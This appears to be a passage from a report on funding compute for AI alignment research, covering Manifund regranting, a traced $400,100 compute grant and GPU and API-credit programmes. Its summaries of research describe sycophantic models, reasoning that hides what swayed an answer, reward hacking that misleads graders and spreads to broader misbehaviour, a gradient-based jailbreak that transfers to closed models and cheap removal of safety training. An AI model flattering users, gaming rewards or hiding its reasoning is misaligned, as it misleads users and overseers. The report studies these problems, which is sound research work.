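The first two rows both include salaries. If half the money for named experiments went on compute, that would be about $83,000, or 4 per cent of the cycle's funding, which would buy some 19,000 hours on an H100 at the higher Runpod price. The true figure could be well above or below this. Some grants, such as *Seer* and *Luthien*, fall under "everything else" because their titles don't show what the work is, and a grant for a software developer's salary may include no GPU time.

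The largest sums went to other kinds of work. Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000, more than twice the total for all the named experiments. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums and a conference venue, received $135,000, and a feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI received $100,000. A donor who gives to regranting to buy GPU time for alignment researchers will therefore mostly fund other things, unless she picks a regrantor who shares her aim.

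The size of regrants is a better fit for compute. The 24 grants for named experiments went to 17 projects, an average of about $9,800 each, which would cover a substantial API study or a few rounds of fine-tuning. Larger requests have also succeeded. Outside this cycle, one alignment project raised $400,100 on Manifund for compute and other expenses.

### Nominations and microgrants

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, gives outside experts a smaller role. According to its page *Grantmaking*, it considers only academics and independent researchers nominated by experts with strong track records, because it can't evaluate many proposals, and it makes the final choice itself. A $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, the large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funds the programme. The four grants FAR.AI lists all support university researchers, at Berkeley, Santa Barbara,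 Maryland and ETH Zurich, on subjects such as attacks that defeat a model's safety training. FAR.AI has said it plans public calls for proposals, which would let researchers apply without a nomination.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI, decides alone which projects to fund. He offers microgrants of $10,000 with no deadline and asks for unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support. Manifund handles the logistics, and its *Find funding, fast* reported in July 2026 that he had made ten grants, mainly for technical AI safety work. Because a proposal needs only Gao's approval, rather than the two judgements a nomination scheme requires, stranger ideas can get funded, but nobody else has to agree that they are worth funding.

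Regranting has also spread to larger funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for fast grants, roughly $20 million in total. Resolution, an alignment research organisation, has its own regranting budget.

### Private knowledge and closed networks

The first argument for regranting is that experts know things donors can't easily find out. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues wanted to study developmental interpretability, which examines how structure forms inside a model as it trains. Their plan was public, but Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher and Manifund regrantor, also knew how Hoogland worked because he had mentored him through MATS. Hubinger became the main funder of a $143,200 grant, with smaller amounts from three other regrantors, and Hoogland's team became the research organisation Timaeus. In *What makes a good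 "regrant"?*, a review of the programme's better and worse grants, Jesse Richardson of Manifund calls this kind of grant the "sweet spot" for regranting.

The FTX Future Fund thought it wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects its regrantors supported. But it said that, for about 80 per cent of the money, it would probably have made the grant without deferring to the regrantor. If both estimates are right, the regrantors contributed mainly by finding projects, which the fund's staff could often have judged themselves. These were the fund's own impressions after a few months, before most projects had produced anything.

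An expert's private knowledge covers only the people they know. A capable researcher in a country with no regrantors can post a proposal on Manifund, but somebody with a budget still has to notice it and trust a stranger. If nobody responds, she can't tell whether funders thought the work was weak or never read the proposal.

An open call doesn't automatically solve this. The FTX fund hoped its call would attract founders from outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. But most of the applications that interested it came from people inside the movement or already working in the fund's fields. Readers pointed out that the call lasted only three weeks, which gave outsiders with full-time jobs little chance to hear about it and develop an idea.

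Manifund tends to recruit from its own network. Its *Who we'd like as regrantors* (September 2026) names 34 people. Fifteen had been Manifund regrantors before, and another four had led projects that got early money from Manifund. Manifund says it wants people who would extend its network to other fields, countries, organisations or age groups, but it lists only one person in that category, a college student on leave to work at Constellation, which also employs one of the past regrantors on the list. There are good reasons to reappoint people who have made good grants, but as a result, a researcher whom the 2023 regrantors would have overlooked has a fair chance of being overlooked again.

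### When regrantors fund people close to them

A regrantor usually knows most about her colleagues, former students and friends, so the grants she is best informed about also tend to have the worst conflicts of interest. Manifund allows regrantors to fund their own projects and says it examines these grants more closely.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 of his Manifund budget to a new publication from his own organisation. Richardson thought this a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting. Donors can give to the Center directly, so one who gives Hendrycks a budget presumably wants him to find things that she couldn't. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example, partly because the publication had existed for only a couple of weeks. He suggested that Manifund look instead at an earlier grant he had made for a test of models' hazardous knowledge,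 which other researchers have since widely adopted.

Manifund's founder, Chen, faced a similar complaint in 2023, when a reader objected that his wife, Rachel Weinberg, had a $50,000 budget despite having little experience. Chen replied that he and Weinberg each had a budget so that they could test the website they were building, and that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her. Weinberg was later one of the four regrantors who backed Timaeus, which helps her record but doesn't address the complaint about how Manifund chose her.

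Grants to mentees are harder to judge. In May 2026 Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind and mentors researchers at MATS, gave $19,000 to a project called *MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning*. Going by its title, the project is part of his own MATS stream. Subliminal learning occurs when a model trained on another model's output picks up traits that the output doesn't visibly express.

A donor could see several advantages in this grant. A mentor knows whether the experiments are going well and whether more money would help. The project also has a supervisor, and the hiring managers interviewed by MATS Research considered supervision scarcer than money. Manifund encourages such grants. It told regrantors that it was more excited by Hubinger's grants to his MATS mentees, who had less money and were less well known, than by a grant he had made to MATS itself.

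But a mentor benefits when his mentees publish good papers, and he would find it awkward to turn down people he works with every week. He may never have heard of someone outside the stream with a better idea. Programmes such as MATS usually provide a compute budget too, so the grant could have paid for compute the mentees would have had anyway. Still, $19,000 isn't much to risk, and nothing on the dashboard shows that any of this happened.

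Disclosure only partly addresses such cases. Readers can see that Nanda funded his own stream, but he still made the decision alone. Hubinger's grant to Timaeus was safer because his mentorship had ended and three other people had contributed from their own budgets. Manifund could require a second regrantor to approve grants to current mentees above, say, $10,000. This might add a few days, and the second regrantor would lack the mentor's knowledge, but they could check whether the price was reasonable and whether the programme would have paid without the grant.

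### Speed and follow-up

A regrantor with her own budget doesn't have to wait for a committee. Speed matters most for small grants to new projects, which often can't continue without the money. Manifund lists compute and travel among the expenses that suit fast grants. Hoogland said the 2023 grant let his team, Timaeus, start months earlier. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, so most of the benefit he could identify was earlier work and greater financial security. Manifund has since claimed a very large return on the grant.

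In October 2023 Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. Long founded the research organisation Eleos AI a year later. A large foundation could have taken more than five weeks just to decide on an application.

Regranting is no longer the only fast way to get a grant. BlueDot Impact's staff decide on grants of up to $20,000 within five days on average, and anyone can apply using a form that takes about 15 minutes. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants of various kinds, worth $9.15 million. A researcher who needs $2,000 of API credits next week may be served as well by a fast, open programme as by a regrantor, and she can apply without knowing a regrantor.

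Fast decisions leave little time for checking, before or after the grant. Manifund suggests that regrantors spend at least five hours a month on the work. If all 14 people who made grants in the 2025 cycle had spent five hours a month for its full 15 months, they would have had about seven hours per grant. In that time they would have had to find projects, review the proposals they rejected, write up their reasons and give grantees any later help. When Manifund launched its programme, one experienced grantmaker suggested hiring someone full-time to investigate applicants and follow up with grantees. Chen was open to the idea, but Manifund still has only about two full-time staff for all its work.

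Weak follow-up also makes it hard to tell whether regrantors choose well. To raise money for 2026, Manifund asked an AI model to rank its past grants and published a list of early successes. The list includes Timaeus, Long's work and two widely used tools for examining models' internals. A few big successes can justify a programme in which most grants achieve little, and Manifund argues that its giving should be judged this way. But the list doesn't give the success rate or compare these projects with those that regrantors turned down, so donors can't use it to tell whether a regrantor chose well or was lucky.

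### Many judges, or the same few

Manifund also argues that full-time grantmakers run out of good opportunities they can assess well: "Many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." A professional with $10 million to give away will eventually reach projects she knows little about, while each new regrantor starts with the best projects in his network. Adding regrantors is also easier than hiring, training and managing more foundation staff.

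The argument depends on regrantors making grants and looking for projects in different places. More than half of the FTX fund's regrantors had made no grants by June 2022, and 11 of the 168 regrants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million regranted. At Manifund, Chen and Ryan Kidd, who leads MATS, made 68 of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle, most of them small. Nanda and Becker allocated about 40 per cent of the money.

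Regrantors also funded many of the same projects. About 64 per cent of the money in the 2025 cycle went to projects funded by more than one regrantor. Five regrantors supported Forethought, and in March 2026 four gave Transluce $10,000 each. Agreement is reassuring if the regrantors judged a project independently, since several experts are less likely to make the same mistake. It is much less reassuring if later regrantors followed the first, or if they all heard about the project from the same friends. The public pages make copying easy, but they also let other funders read the reasons for a grant before making their own decisions, as happened when Timaeus applied for larger grants.

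Sometimes nobody wants to go first. Chen described a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, in which everyone thought the organisations were obviously good but it wasn't clear who should spend their budget on them. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* regrantors each value the project at *b* if anyone funds it, and funding it costs the one who pays *c*. If they all behave alike and choose without consulting each other, the chance that nobody pays is

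(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

If the project is worth twice its cost to each regrantor, the chance that it goes unfunded rises from 25 per cent with two regrantors to 46 per cent with ten. In practice, regrantors can talk to each other and split the cost, as they did with Timaeus. Lightcone Commons, a newer fund that pools money from several donors, lets chosen grantors pay a project immediately and reimburses them from whatever its next round awards to that project. A grantor who pays first therefore loses little if others agree with her.

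The opposite problem is that a single enthusiastic regrantor can fund a project that most others consider harmful. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organisation, for a new benchmark whose details were confidential. Richardson worried that AI companies could use such benchmarks to make their models more capable, and he didn't have enough information to check. Epoch AI also had substantial funding from other sources. Manifund's veto is the main safeguard, but Manifund has promised to defer to regrantors, which limits how often it will use the veto.

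Richardson also questioned a $100,000 grant from Adam Gleave to the French organisation SaferAI. He feared that SaferAI was short of management experience and organisational capacity as well as money, so the grant would achieve less than it would at a group that needed only money. Gleave disagreed, pointing out that SaferAI was one of very few effective AI policy groups in the EU and couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy. Richardson called his own view low-confidence, and Gleave knew the organisation better. Regranting gives people like Gleave a budget so that they can use such knowledge.

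Chen noticed that the grants Richardson considered poor fits tended to be large, to go to established organisations, and to come from one very busy regrantor. He didn't make this a rule, since an established group can sometimes use the money better than a new one. Size alone is also a weak guide to fit. Four grants of $100,000 or more made up a quarter of the 2025 cycle, and at least one of them went to a young group, Lyptus Research, while another went to Apart Research when its funding was about to run out.

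### AI-company staff who fund their own budgets

For 2026, Manifund hoped to raise at least $2 million, enough for 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and try out 20 more with $50,000 each. It also wants regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their own regranting budgets, an approach piloted with Gao's microgrants. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at these companies and had good judgement but, until now, little money to spare.

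Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* invites anyone with at least $50,000 to give away in 2026 to fund their own regranting. The donor decides which grants to make, while Manifund acts as fiscal sponsor, gets the agreements signed and sends the payments. This helps with grants to independent researchers because many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, accounts that mostly pay only registered charities. A researcher working alone would otherwise have to find a fiscal sponsor herself.

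Regrantors who spend their own money have more reason to choose carefully, and there is no outside donor whose wishes they might ignore. But if a regrantor works at an AI company, her wealth may depend on shares in the company whose models the grantee is testing. Even if she doesn't interfere, a researcher who hopes for a second grant or a job may decide to study a competitor's model or leave out an embarrassing result. The information Manifund publishes about each grant would include the regrantor's name, but not what shares she owns.

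One company could also come to dominate regranting. Five of the six people in the AI-company employee category of Manifund's September list work at Anthropic, as does Becker, who appears in another category. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors for AI safety work, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. This policy protects its independence but rules out gifts from several of the people Manifund regards as its best regrantors.

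## One compute grant followed from request to papers

Manifund has had ties to AI-company staff since its first year, when one of its largest grants paid for research supervised by Ethan Perez, then a research scientist at Anthropic who also worked with a group at New York University. In 2023, Perez requested $200,000 for "compute and other expenses" on four alignment projects he was supervising outside the company. Eleven people were working on them full-time, three from universities (Oxford, University College London and New York University) and eight from SERI MATS, as MATS was then called. FAR.AI would administer the money.

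A couple of days before the grant, Perez had told the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner that a shortage of compute and API credits was seriously holding the projects back. Aschenbrenner wrote on the grant's Manifund page that he respected Perez, thought the research worthwhile and put a lot of weight on Perez's enthusiasm for it. He expected the MATS researchers to be fairly junior, so much of the benefit might lie in what they learned. He gave the full $200,000, which he thought would last about two months. Before committing more money, he wanted to see whether OpenAI would cover some of the work with API credits.

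On 24 October he gave the $200,000 he had left. Perez had reported that two papers were finished, three projects were still running and the money would last about six more weeks. He expected costs to rise because the debate project was about to run compute-intensive experiments.

The transaction list on Perez's Manifund profile shows both payments, a separate donation of $100, and withdrawals that match them. The total of $400,100 is about $36,000 for each of the 11 researchers, and nearly 8 per cent of everything Manifund's regrantors had given by July 2026. If Aschenbrenner had the largest budget that Manifund offered in 2023, he gave all of it to Perez's projects.

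### Sycophancy and human feedback

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a preference model to predict their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to write responses that the preference model scores highly. If people like being agreed with, the chatbot may learn to flatter them. Perez wanted to know how much sycophancy comes from this process and how much from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

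His team needed model calls at every step, to write test questions, to query the chatbots they were testing, and to analyse existing human-feedback data.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked the assistants to comment on poems, arguments and maths solutions, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the text. They also challenged correct answers, suggested wrong ones and attributed famous poems to the wrong poet. All five assistants tended to go along with the user. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent, with the largest fall in Llama 2.

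To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's human-feedback data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, which produced 345,000 labels. A statistical model using only these labels correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of people's choices, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors.

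They then examined the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, using 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive, sycophantic response above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the sycophantic response still scored higher on 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions. In another test, they told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 of its responses to each misconception, more than a million in all, and kept the one the preference model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the responses they kept were sycophantic, compared with 25 per cent for an ideal scorer that always ranked truthful responses above sycophantic ones.

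Human feedback was only part of the explanation. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and selecting responses with the preference model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open models at different stages of training and found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent after pretraining but present in every model with further training. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) also found distinct kinds of sycophancy inside a model, even where the responses looked much alike. Measurement remains a weak point. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reported that researchers hadn't tested whether people perceive the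 responses as sycophantic.

### Debate between models

A person with less knowledge than a model may not be able to tell whether the model's answer is right. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can attack it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each debater argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a tool checked whether the quotations were genuine. For comparison, the researchers tried "consultancy", in which a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time and the judge could question the model.

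| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debates are expensive because the models produce far more text than the judge sees. In the main experiment, each debater wrote 16 versions of every argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. With two debaters and three rounds, each debate required 96 drafts, or 38,400 for a set of 400 questions. The stories were typically about 7,000 tokens long. If the API charged for rereading the story with every draft, the input would total about 270 million tokens and cost nearly $1,100 at the price of Claude Opus 5.5. That covers one pair of debaters on one set of questions, before any scoring or judging. Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters.

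In that tournament, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but in consultancy, a more persuasive adviser made the judge less accurate. The human experiments took over a thousand hours of paid work and produced 6,476 judgements. The "other expenses" in Perez's grant might have covered some of these wages, but there is no public breakdown.

In his Manifund request, Perez wrote that his earlier work had shown debate helping people only when models could quote a trusted document. He wanted to test free-form arguments, including arguments about maths. Khan and colleagues instead gave the debaters a trusted document, and warned that without one a debater could invent a story to support the wrong answer. They left open whether debate works when the judge is worse at reasoning, not just less informed, or when the debaters are deceptive. The paper won a best paper award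 at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

### Faithful reasoning and reward hacking

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. One test is to insert a mistake into the reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer may not have depended on the written reasoning. Testing each step of a ten-step chain this way takes ten new responses per question, and Perez wrote in the request that compute was a significant bottleneck for this project.

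A model's stated reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. If a user hints at an answer, the model may argue for it without mentioning the hint. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 not to do this, using a method that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They recorded the model's reasoning on a question without a hint, added a hint towards a random answer, then trained the model to give its original reasoning despite the hint.

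On new tasks, the training cut the influence of such hints by 86 per cent. It also cut the influence of eight other biases, which the researchers hadn't trained against, by an average of 37 per cent. Some of this came from extra training alone, since a control model trained without hints showed reductions of 28 and 12 per cent respectively.

Chua and colleagues trained both versions eight times through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, so they didn't need their own GPUs. Testing 16 models on 600 questions for each of seven biases takes about 67,000 responses, and two more biases had their own tests. By August 2026, the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study were searching for training methods of this kind.

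Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by telling a human grader something false but pleasing. Perez wanted to know whether a model learns to stop when its attempts fail, or gets better at avoiding detection. His team either put many past attempts into long prompts, which made each call expensive, or fine-tuned models on them.

The forum post *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* probably came from this project. It describes eight datasets, four for training and four for testing, and reports that models that learned to exploit one kind of flawed supervision sometimes exploited others. Taylor, Chua and colleagues later found, in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, that training on harmless examples of reward hacking could produce new kinds of reward hacking and, in some cases, broader misbehaviour.

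### A paper outside the original request

One of the two papers that Perez reported finishing by October 2023 wasn't part of the four projects. He described it as extending RLHF to models that handle both images and text. That description matches *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023).

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Writing a formula that rewards a simulated robot for kneeling is difficult, and paying people to judge its attempts is expensive. Rocamonde and colleagues instead used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption, to compare images of the robot with the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling". Closer matches earned higher rewards. The robot learned five of the eight poses they tried, with a 100 per cent success rate on each.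 It learned to kneel only with the largest of the four CLIP models they compared. They used a few Nvidia A6000 GPUs for the work, not API credits.

### Which papers the grant helped pay for

| Paper | Date | Main support its authors acknowledge | Link to the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | October 2023 | MATS, OpenAI credits, Open Philanthropy | Documented by Perez |
| Rocamonde and colleagues | October 2023 | Manifund, Open Philanthropy, ETH Zurich | Documented by Perez and the acknowledgements |
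| Khan and colleagues | February 2024 | MATS, OpenAI, Anthropic, FAR.AI | Inferred |
| Chua and colleagues | March 2024 | MATS, Anthropic, FAR.AI, Open Philanthropy | Inferred |

Perez's October update didn't name the two finished papers, but it credited the grant with helping both and described their subjects closely enough to identify them. The other two papers are linked to the grant by inference, because their subjects match its projects. Perez is an author of both, and their dates fit his forecasts reasonably well. He expected debate results within four months, and the paper appeared in that time. The reasoning paper took more than four months, though he had hoped for one in about two.

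The researchers' names are also consistent with a link between the request and the papers. Sharma, Khan, Chua and their colleagues list six researchers with MATS funding, and Perez's request included eight. Sharma and colleagues thank five of the six for comments, which suggests that all six belonged to one group. The other two people in the request may have worked on reward hacking, the project with the weakest link to a published result.

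The grant money is harder to trace. FAR.AI administered the Manifund grant, so the researchers who thank FAR.AI may have received some of it. But FAR.AI also had other money for Perez's work. Open Philanthropy had recommended $425,800 for salaries and equipment for FAR.AI's projects on misalignment in language models, which Perez led.

OpenAI did provide some support, as Sharma, Khan and their colleagues all thank its academic access programme. Nothing published shows whether Aschenbrenner's enquiry contributed to that support.

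### What the money changed

Additionality is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. The grant's best-documented link is to the paper on robot poses, but the case for additionality there is one of the weakest. In December 2023, two months after that paper, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, described a very similar method. It also used CLIP and found that larger models gave better rewards. Other researchers would have had the main idea by the end of the year even if Manifund had given nothing.

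The sycophancy paper would probably have appeared without the grant too. Most of its 19 authors worked at Anthropic, and some of the most important experiments used Claude 2's preference model, which outsiders couldn't buy access to. The grant was more useful for the tests of the five assistants, because Meg Tong ran most of them as an independent researcher and needed access to models from Anthropic's competitors. With less money, she might have tested fewer assistants or asked fewer questions, and the team might have missed the submission deadline for the ICLR conference.

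The debate project offers the best case that the money mattered. Six weeks from 24 October was 5 December, about two months before the paper appeared, and Perez had said that expensive experiments were still to come. The study might have had a smaller tournament or fewer human judges without new funding. However, Khan and colleagues describe a concurrent project that used the same reading test, run by Ansh Radhakrishnan, an Anthropic researcher and one of their co-authors. His debates lasted one turn and had no human judges. Without the grant, there would probably still have been results on debate between models, but weaker evidence that debate helps people.

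With a smaller budget, the study of faithful reasoning might have included fewer training runs. Averaging over eight runs instead of one reduces the random error from variation between runs by a factor of about 2.8. The 86 per cent fall would probably have been clear from a single run, but some effects on other biases were only 5 or 11 per cent and would have been harder to trust.

Anthropic might also have paid the whole bill. It employed Perez and contributed to both papers published in 2024. If it would have covered the rest, the donor behind Aschenbrenner's budget mostly saved Anthropic money. The published discussion doesn't mention whether Perez asked his employer first. A company might reasonably hesitate to pay for work by people it doesn't employ, especially if much of the money would be spent on a competitor's API.

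A fast grant could have been valuable even if Anthropic had agreed eventually. At the $10,000 a month assumed earlier for a supervised researcher, a month's delay for 11 people would waste up to $110,000. The real loss would be smaller because they would have found some useful work, but it could still be large compared with the $200,000 Aschenbrenner first gave.

The public record isn't enough to determine how much difference the grant made. It doesn't break down the spending by project or separate compute from other costs, and Perez's last update dates from before the second $200,000 was spent. The Manifund page for Perez's grant also lacks details that Aschenbrenner gave for his later grant to Epoch AI, where he listed his reservations, said he had reviewed a budget and declared no conflicts of interest.

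The benefit Aschenbrenner expected from training junior researchers is also hard to trace. James Chua was an independent researcher when he worked on faithful reasoning. He later joined the research group Truthful AI and co-wrote the study of harmless reward hacks, but by then MATS, Anthropic and FAR.AI had all supported him.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* omits the grant from its list of six early successes, although the grant was larger than any of the six. Most of those six helped start or sustain an organisation, and an organisation's later growth is easier to show than one donor's contribution to a paper with several funders.

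## Donated GPUs and free API credits

Before giving Perez more money, Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted to see whether OpenAI would cover some of the work with API credits. Credits would have left more cash for other costs, but Perez's team could have spent them only on OpenAI's models, not on the GPUs used in the robot-pose experiments or on testing Meta's assistant.

| | Cash | Donated GPU time | API credits |
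|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a supplier | Yes | No | No |
| Retrain a model or examine its internals | Yes, if the model is open-weight | Yes, if the model is open-weight | Some companies offer retraining, but not access to internals |
| Test the newest closed models | Yes, from any company that sells access | No | Yes, but only the donor company's |
| Repeat a study after the model's retirement | Yes, if the model is open-weight | Yes, if the model is open-weight | Only if the company still provides access |

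In-kind support is as good as cash to someone who would have bought the same thing anyway. If a researcher has budgeted $2,800 for Claude, $1,000 of Anthropic credits frees $1,000 for rent or another company's models. If she had planned to spend only $300 on Claude, the credits save her $300, and the other $700 goes to experiments she didn't think were worth paying for. Credits can still be a sensible gift, because running the model probably costs the company less than the list price.

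The last row of the table matters when researchers want to repeat an old experiment. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 1.3 and Llama 2 for sycophancy. Anyone with GPUs can still download Llama 2 and repeat the test, but Claude 1.3 is no longer on sale. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company reopens certain retired models in special cases, but researchers must apply separately and pay the standard price.

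### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, lends researchers GPU time on a cluster in Oracle's cloud. Its *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 32 machines with eight A100s each, or 256 GPUs. Running them all for a year would provide 2.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $4.7 million to rent at about $2.10 an hour, the rate used earlier for reproducing Pythia-1B.

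The researcher who fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on insecure code could do the whole project on the Center's cluster. Each of his 15 runs takes six hours on an H100 and might take up to three times as long on an A100. The 15 retrained models would fill 240 of the 500 gigabytes each user gets by default. He wouldn't need to download the original model if it was among the popular ones the Center keeps there, and he could ask the staff for help when something broke.

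Users don't pay for GPU time, so a scheduling program called Slurm sets the order in which jobs run. According to the Center for AI Safety's guide *Running jobs*, a job's priority depends on its size, how long it has waited and how much its group has used the cluster compared with other groups. A group that asks for eight GPUs when it needs two will wait longer next time. Approved projects have no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours, but Slurm gives low priority to jobs that need many GPUs. The center also stops each job after 48 hours unless its staff have agreed to a longer run.

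These two rules make large training runs awkward. Reproducing Pythia-1B on four A100s takes 18 days, so a researcher would have to split the run into nine jobs, saving the model and rejoining the queue after each. With 36 GPUs she could finish in a single 48-hour job if they scaled perfectly, but Slurm would push that job down the queue. Retraining every parameter of a 70-billion-parameter model poses a similar problem because it takes about 1,120 gigabytes of memory, which requires at least 14 GPUs and is more than any single machine in the cluster has.

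The rules suit most alignment experiments better, since fine-tuning and work on a model's internals usually need a few GPUs for hours or days. The Center for AI Safety lists a study by Pranav Gade and colleagues that cost a few hundred dollars. They retrained Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1 per cent of harmful instructions, which showed how easily anyone with a model's parameters can remove its safety training.

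Researchers can also use GPU time to find faults in closed models. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues, with support from the cluster, found a way to automatically generate text that made GPT-4 and other systems ignore their safety training. Their search used gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter a model's output. Commercial APIs don't return gradients, so they ran the search on open-weight models. The resulting text also worked on closed models, which they could test with ordinary access to the commercial products.

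### Who can use the cluster

The Center approves projects rather than people. The lead researcher can add up to four collaborators, or more with the staff's permission, and they all have the same priority. Access lasts for one or two four-month periods, which end soon after the deadlines of three major machine learning conferences. To keep access, the lead researcher must report on the work at the end of each period. Anyone who wants an extension must make a new case, and the Center considers what the team has produced on the cluster so far. People in training programmes and others early in their careers can usually use only certain machines.

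Projects must concern the safety of machine learning. The Center excludes work that makes models more capable in general, even if it also makes them safer. For example, a researcher couldn't use the cluster to develop a training method that reduces false statements only because it makes the model reason better. A user who works on anything outside the approved project can lose access.

By the end of 2024 the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety (2024), but it had become harder to join. The Center's form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, once let anyone apply, though it warned that limited capacity made the cluster primarily for professors. The Center then stopped taking applications through the form. According to its 2025 website, it accepted new outside applicants only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences,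 the philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

This saves the Center work, because Schmidt Sciences has already reviewed the applicants' research. It also means that the cluster does little for researchers who have no other support, since they must win a competitive grant before they can use the donated GPUs. The Center for AI Safety's *Getting Started*, a guide still online in July 2026, tells new users to have their principal investigator contact an administrator, but a researcher working alone has no principal investigator. The guide doesn't give the total number of GPUs, so the cluster may no longer have all 256.

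### A cluster for one laboratory

Open Philanthropy paid for a cluster with a much smaller group of users. Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios*, a database record of the grant, lists it at $1,443,540 over three years. Hofvarpnir was to build and maintain the cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley, and researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence would also use it. The grant comes to about $481,000 a year, enough to rent 26 A100s around the clock at $2.10 an hour each. The actual number of GPUs could differ a good deal, since Hofvarpnir also had to pay for maintenance and may have bought its machines instead of renting them.

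A laboratory with its own cluster can let a job run for three weeks if its members agree. It also pays for all idle time, so each useful hour costs twice as much if the GPUs are idle half the time.

Sharing avoids some of this waste when groups need GPUs at different times. Suppose ten groups each need 80 GPUs for one month in ten. With separate clusters they would need 800 GPUs, but if their busy months never overlapped, they could share 80. In practice, many groups want to meet the same conference deadlines. The Center for AI Safety warns its users that reserving GPUs before those deadlines may be difficult or impossible. A researcher with cash can rent a machine then, though she may have to pay more for it.

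In its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences let applicants request either money for compute or time on its own machines. A professor whose university already runs a cluster might take the money, while one whose students would otherwise spend weeks setting up servers might prefer the machines. Schmidt Sciences also offered help from software engineers.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI credit programmes

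Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program and OpenAI's Researcher Access Program both give away API credits. A researcher can apply without a university post or a large grant.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Responsible deployment, risks and effects on society |
| Usual maximum | $1,000, with more in rare cases | $1,000 |
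| Applications reviewed | First Monday of each month | March, June, September and December |
| Expiry | None stated in the programme's rules | After 12 months, with no extension or renewal |
| Models | Standard models only | Any publicly available model |
| Usage policy | Applies in full | Applies in full |

OpenAI especially encourages researchers to apply if they are early in their careers or have little money. Both companies exclude people in countries where they don't offer their APIs. Anthropic's credits can't be used for unreleased models or fine-tuning. When it published these rules in March 2026, customers could fine-tune Claude only through a preview on Amazon's cloud service, which the credits didn't cover.

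A thousand dollars in API credits pays for many short questions. In the chatbot study, asking Claude Opus 5.5 all 2,000 questions once under each of the five conditions costs $140, so the credits would pay for seven samples of each, or 14 at the batch price. Seven are plenty for estimating the average in each condition. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues reported, the credits would instead pay for 250 hours of work by an AI research agent. But they would cover only about a tenth of the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench.

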